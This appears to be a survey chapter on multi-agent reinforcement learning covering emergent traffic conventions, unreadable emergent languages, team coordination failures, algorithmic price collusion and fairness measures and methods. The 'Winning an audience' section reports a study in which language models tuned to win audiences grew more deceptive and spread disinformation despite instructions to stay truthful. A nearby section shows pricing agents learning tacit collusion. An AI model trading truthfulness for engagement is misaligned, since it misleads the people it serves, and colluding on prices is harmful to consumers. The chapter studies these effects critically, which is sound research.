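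Whether the cars learned the rules depended on traffic and visibility. A car that trained alone had no reason to follow the lights, while cars that trained in denser traffic or with worse scanners ran fewer red lights. A car that sees well can often cross safely on red, so the light gives it little useful information. When there were few cars, they circled the junction like a roundabout instead of forming lanes. Deleting 25% or 50% of the scanner readings made the cars keep to lanes more consistently, but with 75% deleted they no longer learned well. So under the same reward, a rule such as "obey the lights" can be subsumed at a busy junction and undetermined at an empty one.

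The task also did not determine what some of the rules would be. The cars received the state of the traffic light as one of three numbers, and the researchers had to work out from the cars' behaviour which number they treated as red. On the highway, the faster cars took the right-hand lane, where people in countries that drive on the right would expect the slower ones. In heavy traffic, the task may require all cars to follow *some* shared convention, but not necessarily the human one. Cars that will share the road with people need the human convention, and they would probably not learn it from task reward alone unless people, or realistic simulations of them, also drove in the training environment.

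This may also help explain why the cars broke the right-of-way rule, which is to cross in order of arrival, about 15% of the time. Pal and colleagues point out that this order minimises the average wait when all crossings take about the same time. In a simple queue, however, any other order that keeps the junction busy gives the same average wait, so the task may leave the order largely undetermined.

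The simulated cars violated the safe distance 1.55% of the time, about three and a half times the 0.44% rate for human drivers in the data, though the researchers describe the difference as slight. All the cars shared one policy network, which probably made it easier to settle on a convention. If different manufacturers trained their cars separately, the cars might well settle on different conventions.

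Researchers do not always use "implicit" in the same way. *Emergence of Roles in Robotic Teams with Model Sharing and Limited Communication* (O'Flynn and Šiljak, 2025) calls the development of roles among its foraging agents implicit. However, the learning agent earned a larger reward for collecting a resource far from its allies and close to its opponents. The researchers chose these reward terms to encourage roles such as exploring empty areas and disrupting the other team. The terms are therefore an explicit mechanism, even though nobody assigned a role to any particular agent.

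### Coordination and unreadable languages

Agents can learn to coordinate without a separate reward for it if the task is too hard for them to do alone. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020), in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, trained a team of simulated predators to catch one prey. The predators moved on a surface without edges, so the prey could never escape for good. The predators received a reward of 50 for a capture and lost 0.1 at every other step, for up to 500 steps. At first they were faster than the prey, but the researchers gradually slowed them to 60% of its speed, so chasing it in a straight line stopped working.

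At low speeds, these predators caught the prey more often than a team following a hand-written rule for encircling it. They also did better than a team trained the same way whose members could not see each other. In their recorded paths, the predators adjusted to each other as they closed in, and sometimes moved away from the prey to keep the formation intact.

Grupen and colleagues interpret these adjustments as a simple form of communication, similar to that of hunting wolves and dolphins, but describe this evidence as only qualitative. The comparison shows that seeing teammates was important for the task. However, hiding teammates removes both communication and ordinary reactions to their positions, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

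Designers may also want to understand what agents communicate, for example to find out why a team made a mistake. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents that have to talk would invent a language people could read. One agent, the answerer, saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each attribute had four possible values, which gives 64 objects. The other agent, the questioner, could not see the object but had to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape.

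Over two rounds, the two agents exchanged symbols that had no preset meaning. Both gained 1 if the questioner named both attributes correctly and lost 10 otherwise. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest, in three versions of the game.

| Symbols for questioner and answerer | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects | Resulting language |
|---|---|---|---|
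| 64 and 64 | 100% | 25.6% | The answerer mostly ignores the question and sends a code for the whole object |
| 3 and 12 | 100% | 38.5% | The answerer's symbols change meaning with the question and the round |
| 3 and 4, with no memory for the answerer | 100% | 74.4% | Each answer has a fixed meaning for a given question |

With 64 symbols each, the agents in effect memorised a codebook. Two different pairs of symbols, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1, both stood for a filled red triangle. Objects that had not appeared in training had no code, so the questioner often guessed wrong, although it still did better than the success rate of about 6% expected from random guessing.

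The version with 3 and 12 symbols had exactly one symbol for each attribute and one for each value, so the agents could have used a simple, readable language, but they didn't. Consistent meanings appeared only when the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. For example, the answer 1 to a question about colour then always meant blue.

Kottur and colleagues note that a readable language was one of the optimal policies, but that the agents tended to find others that worked equally well. The task reward therefore did not determine whether the language would be readable. The limits on vocabulary and memory were explicit mechanisms, even though the researchers left the reward unchanged. These limits also improved performance on new objects, so readability was useful for a wider task than the one the agents trained on.

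### Agents that work alone but fail together

Some requirements concern a whole team, but designers have to give each agent its own observations and often its own reward. Altmann and colleagues trace the team failures described earlier to the step where designers split the team's specification into one for each agent. Better training can bring each agent closer to its own specification, but it can't correct a mistake in the split.

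Their two grid worlds, where the agents trained separately and could not see each other, show what the split can leave out.

In the coin world, both agents headed for the same coin. One was four steps further away, arrived too late and set off for the next coin, where it was late again. It followed its partner without collecting anything, so the pair needed 20 steps, the length of the partner's route. In the two-room world, the agents reached the doorway at the same time and blocked each other until the episode ended after 30 steps.

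The researchers repaired both worlds, using different methods for agents that planned their routes and agents that learned them.

| Fault | Repair for planning agents | Repair for learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing the same coins | A step in row y costs 0.55 + 0.05y instead of 1, which breaks the tie between two equally distant coins | A coin counts as further away if the other agent is in the path to it |
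| Blocking the doorway | The cost of a step varies across the grid, so that the agents' best routes differ in length | One agent visits an additional target before going to the doorway |

The coin repairs were tested on 20 random arrangements, and the original agents had shown the fault in 15 of them. The repairs saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, the repaired learning agents needed 13 steps and the planning agents needed about 16.8.

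To make the repairs, the researchers had to know the fault in advance and, for the doorway, the layout as well. Agents can still chase the same coin if their paths don't cross until just before they reach it. In the two-room world, only 6 of the 10 training runs converged.

The experiment is good evidence that agents that work well separately may not work well together, but it is weaker evidence about agents that train together. These agents had never lost reward by getting in each other's way, and they could not see each other. The team has to get through the doorway to do its task, so giving way there is arguably part of the task. With joint training and suitable observations, the agents might have learned to take turns.

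### Learning to keep prices high

Agents with separate rewards can also learn to coordinate in ways that harm other people. Competition authorities want sellers to set prices independently, but sellers can earn more if they all keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two pricing programs competing in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices, remembered both programs' prices from the previous period, and received its own profit as its reward. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody instructed them to collude.

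The researchers compared the programs' average profit with the profits they would have made under competition and as a monopoly:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 if the programs together earn as much as a monopoly would. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9.

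The researchers calculated each program's best response to the other to check whether prices were high just because the programs had learned badly and missed chances to undercut each other. In one representative setting, Δ averaged 85%, and in about half the sessions neither program could have earned more by changing its own strategy. Across all sessions in that setting, the average loss from imperfect play was about 0.2%.

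The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one program lowered its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Punishment deters price cuts only if the programs give enough weight to future profits. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35, which makes future profits count for much less, reduced Δ from over 80% to 16%. Δ rose again at even lower discount factors. Punishment can't explain that rise, because it hardly affects programs that give future profits so little weight, so some high prices can come from poor learning.

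The three classes need a small change when agents have separate rewards, because there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone. One option is to consider approximate Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. When sellers value future profits enough, these equilibria include competitive prices and many higher prices backed by punishment. Competitive pricing is therefore undetermined, and the programs usually learned one of the more profitable equilibria. If both programs belonged to one firm and shared its total profit as a reward, competitive pricing would be conflicting.

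It is less clear whether this would happen in a real market. *Artificial Collusion*, a later paper in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Competitors would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and possible prices, even though another pricing rule would serve them better. The paper concludes that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

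The objection about time is strong. In the middle of the range of settings, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. This is about 97 years if they change prices every hour, and 19 months if they change them every minute. Calvano and colleagues accept that the timescale is an open issue, but add that prices start to rise much earlier. Firms could also train their programs in a simulator, but would need a good model of their competitors. The experiment shows that a profit reward doesn't prevent collusion, but not how likely collusion is in practice.

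### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that competition can also make language models less truthful. They optimised the models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Unlike the agents in the other experiments, language models learn from large amounts of human text before being trained for a particular task.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
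|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These problems appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. An instruction is an explicit mechanism, but it may be weak if training rewards something else.

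The percentages are increases, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. The social media models produced nearly three times as much disinformation as before, which is much more serious if it was already frequent. The figures also don't show that the models had to deceive people to win. Truthfulness was undetermined if an honest model could have gained as many votes, and conflicting if it could not. Researchers could investigate this by penalising false claims during training and measuring how much of the gain in votes remains.

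### Should designers drop a requirement that agents already meet?

Ritz and colleagues suggest that designers could drop a requirement that isn't needed to earn the reward, and there are some reasons to agree. Designers have to choose a weight for every penalty they add, and in the smart factory some penalties slowed the agents down. Test runs could also reveal rules that serve no purpose, which people might otherwise keep out of habit.

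A requirement can move from one class to another even when the requirement and the reward stay the same. In the example with two aisles, the robots mostly avoid the east aisle because it takes two steps longer. Suppose people work in the east aisle, and the rule exists to limit how often robots pass them. The factory then installs a machine that lengthens the west route from 8 steps to 12. The east aisle is now faster, and robots that follow the rule earn at least 0.18 less per delivery than those that ignore it. The rule has changed from subsumed to conflicting, and retraining would encourage the robots to drive past the people on every trip.

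Several experiments show that trained agents can fail when conditions change and they get no further training. The agents that Kottur and colleagues trained understood each other perfectly until they had to discuss unfamiliar objects. The agents in Altmann and colleagues' grid worlds failed when they were given a new partner. In the experiment by Grupen and colleagues, predators caught the prey less often when the researchers slowed the predators down without retraining them. All of these agents failed at the task itself, which people would notice quickly. If agents broke a safety rule but still delivered items on time, the problem could easily go unnoticed for longer.

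Agents may also lose a habit through further training. The cars that Pal and colleagues trained in light traffic ran more red lights than those trained in heavy traffic, so a car that learned in a busy city might gradually stop obeying the lights if it continued to learn in a quiet town. How fast this would happen is unclear, because the study compared separate training runs and did not follow the same cars from one place to another. El and Zou found more direct evidence that changing incentives can weaken a requirement, as disinformation increased when they optimised models for engagement.

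The proposal is more reasonable if it applies only to the reward. Designers use the specification to decide what to test, and a rule may be worth testing even if the agents currently follow it. They can therefore leave a subsumed requirement out of the reward, keep it in the specification and continue to count violations.

Developers should count violations again whenever the layout, the team or the reward changes, and include situations that make breaking the rule attractive, such as a blocked west aisle. They can also estimate how much reward agents would lose by breaking the rule. If a planned change to the factory would reduce this loss below ε, they should add an explicit mechanism before retraining the agents. A hard constraint needs an explicit mechanism from the start, because agents can lose almost no reward by breaking a rule occasionally, even if they would lose a lot by breaking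 it often.

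## Does a shared reward produce fair outcomes?

A shared reward gives every agent the same amount, but it doesn't determine how the agents divide the work or which of them makes a catch or a delivery. In the most direct experiment, three simulated pursuers learned to cooperate well under a shared reward, but one of them made most of the captures. In other tasks, a shared reward produced more even results than separate rewards in one case and less even results in another. Designers who want an even division first have to decide what should be divided evenly, and they usually have to add a mechanism for it.

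### Four meanings of "fair"

Suppose three robots make 12 deliveries in a day. The first makes 8, the second 3 and the third 1, and each robot earns a reward of 1 per delivery.

One standard is equal reward. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, measure it with Jain's fairness index, which for rewards x₁ to xₙ is

JFI = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The index is 1 if all agents receive the same reward and 1/n if one agent receives everything. For the three robots it is 144 / (3 × 74), or about 0.65. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. The CV is 0 when all rewards are equal, and it is 0.90 for the three robots.

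Neither number depends on how much the team delivers. If three robots make 2 deliveries each, they score perfectly on both, although the team now delivers half as much. A social welfare function avoids this by combining all the returns into one number. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require such a function to meet three conditions. It must not depend on which agent gets which return, and it must rise if any agent gains and none loses. It must also rise if a better-off agent passes part of its return to a worse-off one, as long as this doesn't simply reverse their positions.

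The generalised Gini function meets all three. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Zimmer and colleagues use the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which give the three robots a combined score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.125 × 8 = 2.25. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists two simpler measures, the lowest return and the product of all returns.

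| Deliveries | Jain's index | CV | Lowest | Generalised Gini | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.25 | 24 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 64 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.75 | 8 |

All the welfare measures rank the row with 4 deliveries each first, but they order the other two rows differently. A designer who maximises the lowest return would give up half the deliveries to raise the third robot from 1 delivery to 2. The generalised Gini function and the product both rank the row that keeps all 12 deliveries higher.

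Equal workload is a separate standard, because the robot with one delivery may have driven the furthest. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) treats an even workload as a constraint and adjusts the constraint's strength during training. Designers must also decide which rewards count. According to *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), an earlier method in which agents give each other gifts improved fairness when its designers counted the gifts as well as the agents' own rewards.

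The last standard is independence from identity, which has to be judged over many episodes. If the robots draw lots each morning and the winner makes all 12 deliveries, the team meets this standard, because knowing which robot is which doesn't help an observer predict their rewards. Jain's index is still at its minimum of 1/3 every day. If one robot always makes 5 deliveries, another 4 and the third 3, the team fails the standard, because an observer can predict each robot's reward exactly from its identity, even though Jain's index is 0.96.

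### One pursuer makes most of the captures

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022) tested the effect of a shared reward in a pursuit game much like the one described earlier. Three pursuers chased an evader that moved at speed 1.0 and followed a fixed rule, steering away from the pursuers and towards the wider gaps between them. Each pursuer used its own network to choose its heading.

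Over 125,000 training episodes, the researchers lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4. They then tested the trained teams at a series of fixed speeds, using 100 trajectories at a time and averaging over five random seeds. They treated speed as a measure of skill because pursuers no faster than the evader have to work together.

One group of teams received a shared reward for captures, and the other received individual rewards. The shared-reward teams kept up their capture rate until their speed had fallen to 0.5, half the evader's. The individually rewarded teams' capture rate dropped quickly once their speed had fallen to 1.0, equal to the evader's, because their members had learned little more than to chase the evader separately.

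The successful teams divided into roles. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made the capture, and at a speed of 1.0 one pursuer made most of the captures. Nobody had assigned these roles, and training determined which pursuer became the capturer. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, later concluded that a shared reward is necessary for sophisticated coordination but does not by itself encourage fairness. A shared reward is probably necessary only in games like this one, where slow agents can't succeed alone.

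To measure fairness, Grupen and colleagues use mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If R is the reward and Z is the agent's identity, then

I(R;Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much knowing an agent's identity reduces uncertainty about the reward. Here R is each agent's own contribution, meaning whether it made the capture. A team has exact team fairness if I(R;Z) = 0, and approximate team fairness if I(R;Z) is no larger than a small number.

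The score in the experiment is the entropy of an even split minus the entropy of the actual captures. For example, if three pursuers make 80%, 10% and 10% of the captures, the entropy is 0.92 bits. An even split has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the score is 0.66. If one pursuer makes every capture, the score is 1.58. This score measures distance from an even split rather than the mutual information in the definition, but it is also 0 when all the pursuers make equally many captures.

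Below a speed of 0.9, the score was low even for the shared-reward teams. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to failed hunts, in which all the pursuers share equally in the failure. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that these teams still caught the evader at a speed of 0.5. The evidence for unfair roles is therefore clearest when the pursuers are about as fast as the evader.

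Individual rewards did not prevent unfairness either. Between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6, captures temporarily became less evenly distributed within individually rewarded teams. One pursuer still caught the evader occasionally and kept learning from those captures. The others stopped earning rewards, slowly lost the chasing behaviour they had learned and came to depend on that teammate.

### Why identical policies are fair on average

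The researchers' remedy, Fairness through Equivariance (Fair-E), gives all the pursuers the same policy. Equivariance means that if two agents swap places, they also swap actions. The proof that this gives exact team fairness assumes that the agents are identical in everything that affects performance, such as top speed, and that every arrangement of starting positions is as likely as the same arrangement with the agents swapped.

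1. Let σ be an operation that swaps agents. If all the agents use the same policy, swapping them in state s swaps their actions, so π(σ·s) = σ·π(s).
2. Because the agents are identical, the environment responds in the same way after the swap. The probability of moving from s to s′ equals the probability of moving from σ·s to σ·s′.
3. The same holds for a whole episode, since its probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all its steps, and none of these change.
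4. For every episode in which agent 1 makes the capture, there is therefore an equally likely episode in which agent 2 makes it. Identity reveals nothing about reward, and I(R;Z) = 0.

Suppose two pursuers have identical policies, each starts nearest to the evader in half of all episodes, and the nearest one always makes the capture. Each then makes half the captures. If agent 1's charging station is beside the evader's usual entrance, agent 1 starts nearest more often and makes more than half the captures, although the policies are still identical. If agent 2 has a worn motor, it may not make the capture even when it starts nearest. An equal split also requires that the policy not receive the agent's name or number as an input, or it could learn to treat agent 1 differently.

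The proof covers only averages over episodes. Outcomes within a single episode can be much less equal, as an experiment by Jiang and Lu shows. Four agents with the same network weights competed in a 5 × 5 grid for one resource that only one agent could occupy at a time. When each agent maximised its own reward, one agent occupied the resource 88% of the time on average, and the worst-off agent got nothing. The CV was 1.57, against a maximum of 2 for four agents. If the starting positions were interchangeable, every agent had the same chance of getting the largest share, but the outcome within an episode was still close to winner-takes-all.

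### The price of fairness

Fair-E spread the captures much more evenly. But as the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9, their capture rate fell far faster than that of pursuers with separate policies. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to slow pursuers needing roles, which identical policies rule out. The proof rules out only permanent roles, however. Identical pursuers could still follow a rule such as "whoever is nearest captures and the others herd", so part of the loss may come from how hard such a rule is to learn.

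A softer version, Fairness through Equivariance Regularization (Fair-ER), lets each pursuer keep its own policy but penalises it for choosing different headings from its teammates in the same state. Pursuer i maximises

J(πᵢ) − λ · average of [1 − cos(πᵢ(s) − πⱼ(s))]

J(πᵢ) is the ordinary return, and the average runs over states and the other pursuers j. The term in brackets is 0 if two headings are the same, 0.5 if they differ by 60 degrees and 2 if they are opposite. The researchers chose the cosine because headings are circular. Headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, but their squared difference would be very large. The weight λ sets how much similarity matters compared with captures, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

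During training, teams with λ up to 0.5 performed better than Fair-E teams as the task became harder. Teams with λ = 1.0 performed worse than Fair-E teams, although Fair-E is supposed to be the stricter method. In the tests, teams with λ between 0.1 and 0.5 maintained their capture rate until speed fell to about 0.7, but became slightly less fair. The researchers had to find suitable values of λ by hand.

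Across all the values tested, fairness reduced captures little or not at all until pursuer speed fell below about 0.8. Below that speed, captures dropped steeply for teams with a large λ. Fast pursuers have many good ways to catch the evader, including some that spread the captures evenly, but slow pursuers may have hardly any that work without fixed roles. In the terms used earlier, an even split seems to be undetermined by the task when pursuers are fast, and it may become conflicting when they are slow.

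### Does it matter who makes the capture?

One objection to calling these teams unfair is that every pursuer on a shared-reward team receives the same reward for a capture, whoever makes it. The teams are therefore fair by the standard of equal reward, and only the number of captures differs between pursuers. If one company owns all the robots and they wear out at the same rate, it is hard to see whom this difference harms.

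Which robot makes the capture does matter if capturing has consequences that the reward leaves out. Three contractors might each supply one robot and be paid per capture, or capturing might damage a robot's gripper. The robots might also serve different people. Zimmer and colleagues define fairness over users rather than agents because a long queue at a junction wrongs the drivers, not the traffic-light controller. Fixed roles can also make a team fragile. If the only pursuer that has learned to finish a hunt breaks down, the others may not be able to replace it, though the experiment didn't test this.

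An equal split of captures doesn't imply an equal split of work, because a pursuer that herds the prey may travel as far as the one that captures it, or further. A designer concerned about battery use should therefore measure distance travelled. Training determines which pursuer becomes the capturer, so each has the same chance of the role before training starts. Researchers who pooled captures from many separately trained teams could therefore easily miss the inequality within each team.

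### Averages and individual shares

Jiang and Lu tested a shared reward in tasks where agents collect resources for themselves. The "Avg" agents all received the team's average reward, while each "Independent" agent received its own. The table shows the results for the four agents that competed for one resource.

| Training objective | Resource in use | CV | Worst-off agent's share of time | Best-off agent's share of time |
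|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (Independent) | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average reward (Avg) | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Lowest reward (Min) | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Fair-Efficient Network (FEN) | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Sharing the reward halved the coefficient of variation, but the best-off agent still had about nine times as much of the resource as the worst-off. This isn't surprising, because the shared reward is an average, which is the same whichever agent occupies the resource. Rewarding the team for its lowest share made the shares more even but left the resource empty more than half the time. The lowest share depends on all four agents, which makes credit assignment difficult.

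A manufacturing task gave the opposite result. Five agents collected gems, and each needed a different mix to make its own part. A product required one part from every agent. Avg agents had a CV of 0.63, compared with 0.38 for Independent agents. One Avg agent made 71 parts, but the group completed only 9 products, compared with 19 for the Independent agents. Making products required an even output of parts, but the agents were rewarded for gems and parts, not for finished products, so the result reflects a poor choice of reward as much as the effect of sharing it.

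Jiang and Lu's own method, FEN, rewards each agent for staying close to the average. It works as follows.

1. Each agent keeps a running average of its reward per step, uᵢ.
2. The agents estimate the team's mean, ū. In a large team, each agent can do this by repeatedly exchanging estimates with its neighbours.
3. A controller in each agent receives the reward (ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|), where c is the largest reward available in one step and ε is 0.1.
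4. At fixed intervals, the controller chooses one of four sub-policies. The first has learned to collect as much reward as possible. The other three have learned to behave in distinct ways, which in practice often means keeping away from the resource.

If the four agents keep the resource in constant use, their average share ū is 0.25. A controller whose agent has exactly this share receives a reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 per step. The reward drops to about 0.23 if the agent has twice that share or nothing. A controller whose agent has too much therefore has a strong incentive to let others use the resource. Jiang and Lu found that controllers mostly chose the first sub-policy when their agent was below average and one of the other sub-policies when it was above.

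FEN agents kept the resource in use 90% of the time, with a coefficient of variation of 0.17. Agents trained with the same reward but without the sub-policies shared the resource about as evenly but kept it in use only 57% of the time, so the agent's structure mattered about as much as the reward. In the manufacturing task, FEN agents completed 48 products.

In a third task, ten agents grew larger and faster with every ghost they consumed, so those that got ahead early tended to stay ahead. When the agents maximised their own rewards, one consumed more than 200 ghosts and another almost none. FEN agents shared the ghosts more evenly and also consumed more in total than any other team, including the Avg team. The Avg agents' objective was the team's total divided by ten, so a policy like that of the FEN agents would have scored higher on that objective than the one they learned. Their uneven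 result must therefore be at least partly due to a failure of learning rather than to the objective itself.

### Envy and guilt

When agents have separate interests, designers can change how each agent values the others' results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, having more. With a as the weight of envy and b as the weight of guilt, agent i receives

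uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(n−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(n−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other agents. Rewards in a game arrive at different moments, so the researchers replaced r in the comparisons with a running total that gives older rewards less weight. They got their best results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. For the robots with 8, 3 and 1 deliveries, these weights give 7.7, −9.55 and −21.5.

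The researchers tested five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Agents in both games can fine each other, which lowers the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary agents that learned from their own rewards did badly in both games.

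Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. Envy didn't help there, since fining other agents clears no waste. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, and one envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples by fining the others for overharvesting. Delaying the envy or guilt signal removed the benefit. The researchers conclude that these signals help by giving agents early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

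The robot example shows why envious agents use fines so heavily. If the third robot makes another delivery, its score rises from −21.5 to −15.5. If it fines the first robot instead, its score rises to about −8.6, even though the fine delivers nothing and reduces the two robots' combined reward by 51. Hughes and colleagues report that the Harvest groups lost huge amounts of reward through fines. Selfish agents could exploit guilty ones, and cooperation in Cleanup required a large share of guilty agents.

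The experiment aimed for cooperation, which isn't the same as an even division of labour. In Cleanup, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Inequity aversion also did poorly in Jiang and Lu's comparison, with a CV of 0.69, but they used the weights that had worked best in the apple games and acknowledge that other weights might have changed the result.

### Optimising welfare directly

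Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) object in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that both FEN and inequity aversion make the reward depend on the past. With everything else the same, an agent that moves to the resource can get a high reward if it has had little so far and a low one if it has had a lot. This breaks the standard theory's assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and actions. Designers can reduce the problem by letting agents observe the running totals, as Hughes and colleagues did, because the totals become part of the state.

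A welfare function avoids the problem because it applies to the agents' expected returns and does not change their rewards. One family of such functions, α-fairness, sums x^(1−α)/(1−α) over all returns x, or log x if α = 1. At α = 0 the sum is the total return, and as α grows the lowest return matters more. In training, each agent's improvement is weighted by 1/x^α. With α = 1, an extra delivery by the robot that has made 1 counts eight times as much as an extra delivery by the robot that has made 8.

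Zimmer and colleagues found that a fair objective was not enough. Agents trained directly on a welfare function receive a signal that mixes their own results with everyone else's, so they can lose useful skills because of what others did. Their solution, Self-Oriented Team-Oriented networks (SOTO), gives each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy learns to maximise the agent's own return. The team-oriented policy learns to maximise welfare, using the agent's observations, its neighbours' estimated returns, and the action probabilities that the self-oriented policy suggests. An agent that has fallen behind can then follow the self-oriented policy's suggestion.

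At the start of training, each agent always uses its self-oriented policy. The probability of using it falls steadily to zero by the halfway point, after which only the team-oriented policy acts and learns. In the task with ten growing agents, SOTO did better on every reported measure than training on the same welfare functions without the self-oriented policy. With the generalised Gini function, it also reached a higher total and a more even distribution than FEN.

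The researchers also simulated nine junctions, each with an agent controlling its traffic lights and some with much more traffic than others. SOTO achieved the lowest waiting times. FEN failed to converge and had the longest total waiting time, worse than choosing lights at random. Zimmer and colleagues had predicted trouble because FEN relies on the assumption that all agents have equal access to resources, and a busy junction can't match the waiting times of a quiet one. The rewards were negative waiting times, and the α-fairness formula doesn't work for negative returns unless designers first shift them.

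In their single-resource task, WQMIX, a variant of QMIX that trains agents on the team's shared reward, did well on total income but had the worst CV of all the methods.

SOTO's theory guarantees only that welfare ends up within some distance of the best possible value, and the distance depends on estimation errors. Xu and colleagues' method updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each update accounts for the agents that have already changed and limits how far the policy can move. If the agents can calculate their expected returns exactly, the method guarantees that α-fair welfare never falls from one round to the next and that the team approaches a Nash equilibrium. The team may still get stuck at a poorer outcome if improving it would require two agents to change together. The practical versions use approximations, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to them. In Cleanup and a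 version of Harvest, these versions reached fairer outcomes and higher totals than the same algorithms trained on the plain total.

The two methods differ in what they average. Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to returns averaged over all episodes, so the robots that draw lots for 12 deliveries count as earning 4 each. Xu and colleagues apply it separately to each starting state, so if the starting positions determine which robot wins, the outcome counts as unequal even when every robot wins equally often.

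### Fairness without a mechanism

Fairness rarely emerged clearly without an explicit mechanism in these experiments. The closest case is the pursuit game with individual rewards. When the pursuers were fast, all three chased the evader directly and made fairly even numbers of captures. This depended on the task being easy, and the captures became uneven for a time after the researchers slowed the pursuers down.

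Fairness by identity can also arise as a side effect. Developers often give identical agents the same network weights to speed up training, as Jiang and Lu did in two of their tasks. By the proof described above, sharing weights makes the agents' average rewards equal if their starting positions are interchangeable, but it does little to equalize their rewards within any single episode.

Wang and Xie developed a program that searches for unfair episodes of a trained team. It first runs the team from random starting states, then selects the runs that a statistical model predicts to be unfair or in which agents were nearly undecided between actions. At a random moment in each selected run, it slightly changes the agents' positions and speeds and lets the team continue from there. It then repeats the process with the most promising results. An episode counts as unfair if Jain's index is at or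 below a chosen threshold.

They tested teams trained with QMIX and with independent Q-learning in three simulated tasks, allowing 18,000 episodes per search. In all six combinations of algorithm and task, the program found more unfair episodes than any of four other testing methods, and on average 221% more than the best of them. Because the program searches for unfair episodes, these figures measure how well the search works, not how often the teams are unfair in normal use.

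The threshold also needs some judgement. In one task, one agent had twice the skill level of its two teammates, so equal rewards may not be the right standard. In another, pursuers lost reward for every unit of distance from their prey, so a pursuer that hangs back to cut off an escape counts as badly treated under the index. Before using such a test, designers need to decide whether a role like this is unfair or just part of the task.

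## Why do some requirements slow or stop learning?

When agents don't meet a requirement on their own, designers often add a penalty for breaking it. The penalty can slow learning or stop agents from learning the task, even if the best possible team would never incur it. Agents may give up on an action before they have learned to do it well, or avoid cooperating because their partners are still unreliable. They may also lose reward for their teammates' mistakes. If designers change the reward partway through training, some of what the agents have learned becomes wrong.

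### Penalties that discourage trying

Untrained agents make many mistakes, so a penalty for mistakes affects them far more than it affects skilled agents. In the smart factory, an agent earns 1.0 for a finished task, and the designers charge 0.2 for using a machine. Suppose an untrained agent picks the right machine with probability p. If the charge applies to every use, the agent's average immediate gain from queueing instead of standing still is

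p · 1.0 − 0.2

The step cost of 0.1 cancels out because the agent pays it either way. Below p = 0.2, standing still looks better. If the charge applies only to wrong uses, the gain is

p · 1.0 − (1 − p) · 0.2 = 1.2p − 0.2

and the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. Larger charges raise both thresholds.

| Charge | Threshold if every use counts | Threshold if only wrong uses count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
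| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In a factory with ten equally common types of machine, an agent that has one task left and queues at random would have p = 0.1. It would lose reward on average by trying if the penalty were above about 0.11, whichever way the designers count it.

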